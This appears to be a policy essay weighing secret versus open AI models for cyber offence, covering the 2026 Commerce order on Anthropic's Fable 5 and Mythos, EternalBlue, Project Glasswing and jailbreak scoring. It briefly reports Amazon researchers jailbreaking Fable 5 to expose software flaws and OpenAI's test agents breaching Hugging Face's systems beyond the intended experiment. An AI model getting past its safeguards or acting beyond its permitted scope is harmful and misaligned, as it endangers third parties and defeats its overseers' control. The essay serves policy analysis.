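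Anthropic used the same reasoning against the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all the models the company tested could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. If this is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic was judging its own product and wanted the order lifted, and the government has not published its evidence.

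Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common way to score such bypasses, known as jailbreaks. The first of four proposed criteria is how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, which measures marginal risk. The others are how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could learn the technique.

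One weakness of the marginal test is its moving baseline. Suppose each new model makes serious attacks 5 per cent more common than they were with the previous one. Each increase may look acceptable, but after 20 releases such attacks would be about 2.7 times as common. A regulator can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

The test can also apply to secret programmes, by comparing what an agency can do with its secret model to what its rivals and overseers can do with the models available to them. If good open models exist, a secret model of the same quality gives its owner little extra power. This benefit of open release shrinks as the secret model's lead over open models grows.

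### How far open models are behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference on its Capabilities Index was 8 points. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, scored about 158. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

Four months may be an underestimate. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. OpenAI took more than eight months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later findings of six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Hacking is the more relevant ability for secret programmes, so its lag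 matters more here than the average.

None of these figures measures how far open models are behind models that no outsider has tested. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but without a score, and a model whose existence is secret would not appear at all. For example, if open models are four months behind the best commercial model and a secret model is six months ahead of it, the open models are ten months behind the secret one, but the published lag would be only four months.

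Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. During those weeks, anyone judging by public models would have underestimated how well the best AI could find software flaws. A government could keep such a lead hidden for longer because it has no product to sell.

Developers can also use the lag to estimate roughly how much time they gain by withholding a model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. Defenders can use that time to repair their software, but a policy that relies on keeping an ability scarce for many years would need much stronger evidence that rivals can't catch up.

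### From a secret tool to a worldwide attack

A secret capability can suddenly become public. The NSA discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool, later known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. According to the Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA learned that the tool had been stolen and warned the company. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

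On 12 May someone used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital and other health trusts. The health service estimated that it had to cancel around 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The NotPetya attack a month later used the same tool.

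Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry spread, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The NSA may have used its tool carefully for years, but the public was still harmed after the agency lost control of it. Estimates of the danger from secret programmes will therefore be too low if they include only the harm an agency itself might do.

If thieves stole a secret model and published its weights, secret use would become open release, as happened with EternalBlue. EternalBlue exploited one flaw, which Microsoft could fix, but a stolen model could keep finding new ones, and its original owner couldn't change the copies. Defenders would have to fix each flaw as they learned of it.

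### Project Glasswing's chosen users

Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. It offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Partners were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

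Anthropic picked organisations whose failure would do the most damage. For most of the new partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but a private company chose and applied it, and no public authority decided which country's power company should get the model first.

Some of the chosen users were US intelligence agencies, which tested Mythos on their own classified networks through the project. Anthropic could ask a bank with restricted access how it used the model and expect a full answer, but it could not expect one from an agency using the same model on a classified network.

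Restricted access also tends to widen. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced hacking abilities to defend themselves. In October it replaced its invitations with a three-level access programme that security teams can apply to join. If 200,000 organisations had access and each had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 18 per cent. With that many users, a developer would need nearly the same safeguards as for a public product.

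### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive a letter, which a US official confirmed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

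Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and notes that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

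| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The public | A set of US organisations, with more to follow |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He lifted the controls four days later. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

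Under the order, one official's list determined for a few days who could use what Anthropic considered the best hacking model in the world. This was not a secret programme, because the order did not reserve the models for the government and Anthropic announced it the same day. Restricted access would become secret use if a government put only its own agencies on such a list and forbade the company to talk about it.

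There were few checks on the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a type of letter that lets it confidentially impose a licence requirement on a single company. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it.

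The same essay doubts that the order was lawful. Export rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner, and someone who gets the weights clearly receives the technology, while someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer. The government could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. But under the department's rules, merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

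Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available to the public. If courts applied that exemption to AI, the government would have the least power over models whose weights anyone can download, even though those are the hardest to control. The exemption might also give a developer that feared such an order a reason to publish its weights first.

### Who finds the faults

The Fable case shows how outsiders can find a fault that testers missed or thought minor. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers then reported a method that worked. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the method more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocked ordinary users' harmless programming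 requests more often.

Amazon could have found the same fault in an open model, but Anthropic could not have added the filter to copies on other people's computers. If the model had been secret, Amazon's researchers could not have tested it. Suppose each tester has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a fault. Twenty cleared testers would together have an 18 per cent chance of finding it, while 1,000 outside users would almost certainly find it. However, the first outsider to find it may be an attacker, which is a good reason to let friendly testers try the model first.

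A secret programme may also be worse at judging its safety. Bostrom suggests that developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about ability, because users soon notice that a system is weak, but an unsafe one may work well until it fails. Outsiders have less reason to be optimistic than a small, security-cleared team that has spent years on a project, and such a team will probably find it hard to tell a general that the system isn't safe.

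Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own test. OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done but took a week after the attack ended to connect those records to the breach.

If an intelligence agency had been running the test, Hugging Face might have detected the intrusion just as quickly, but it would probably not have learned who was behind it. The agency would have had strong reasons to stay silent, and outside investigators could not have studied the agents' records. Hugging Face might have blamed criminals or a foreign state. If the victim had been a Chinese military contractor, Beijing might have mistaken an accident for a deliberate attack.

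A failed intrusion gives its target much less reason to raise the alarm. Public websites receive automated probes all the time, so a US agency that noticed OpenAI's agents probing its site that summer would have struggled to trace the probes to an AI laboratory's experiment. OpenAI could recognise them from its own records. A secret programme would have the same kind of records but would be unlikely to publish what it found in them.

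Someone who misuses an open model on a private computer leaves no records with the developer, so investigators have to start from the damage, as they did with WannaCry. This makes the misuse hard to trace to a person, although many researchers can examine the model and learn what it can do.

### Remedies that conflict

Governments want to test powerful models before the public gets them. After the June order, Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for the tests. Earlier access should help officials catch a dangerous model before its release. But if the testers work for an intelligence agency that has its own uses for the model, longer tests also give that agency a longer head start on everyone else.

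Monitoring has a similar drawback. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A government looking for its critics would also want a record of what millions of people asked an AI. A shorter storage period would protect users better but make slow, careful attacks harder to detect.

Tight security makes model weights harder to steal, and so reduces the chance of another leak like EternalBlue. A programme that employs 20 people instead of 200, for example, has fewer potential spies. But it also has fewer people who understand all of the work and could recognise and report an abuse.

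Restrictions on open release create the broadest conflict. If a government banned the publication of powerful weights, terrorists and criminals would have a harder time getting them. So would universities, small countries and opposition parties, which would then depend on a few companies and on the governments that can give those companies orders. Foreign users briefly experienced that dependence under the June order. A ban is easier to justify for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that is merely the best at programming.

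### Remedies that help with both

Fixing software flaws reduces the danger from every kind of attacker, including criminals with open models and agencies with secret ones. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws fast enough, rather than finding them. If maintainers could fix 100 serious flaws a week, they would need almost two years to fix the 10,000 that the first Glasswing partners found. Governments could pay for more of this work, although their own intelligence agencies would lose some of the flaws they exploit.

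Clear legal rules on blocking a release would also help with both. Anthropic objected to the June order but said it wanted the government to have the power to stop unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could require written reasons, a review by a second agency and an expiry date. Officials could then stop a dangerous product, but would find it harder to use a confidential letter to decide who gets powerful AI. The law could also let them keep technical details secret for a while without hiding that an order exists.

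Developers and agencies can share some information without sharing model weights. Bostrom considers openness about safety methods almost entirely good, and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and who controls it. He is less sure about publishing what AI can do, which would help societies prepare but could also speed up a race and show a government when to take over a leading developer.

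An agency with a secret programme could start by telling a cleared legislative committee how far its best model is ahead of the best public one on a few agreed tests. The committee would learn whether the agency had an ordinary tool or an ability that nobody else could match. The figures would give a terrorist almost no help, but a rival state would find them valuable if they leaked, so the agency would have a plausible reason to refuse to share them.
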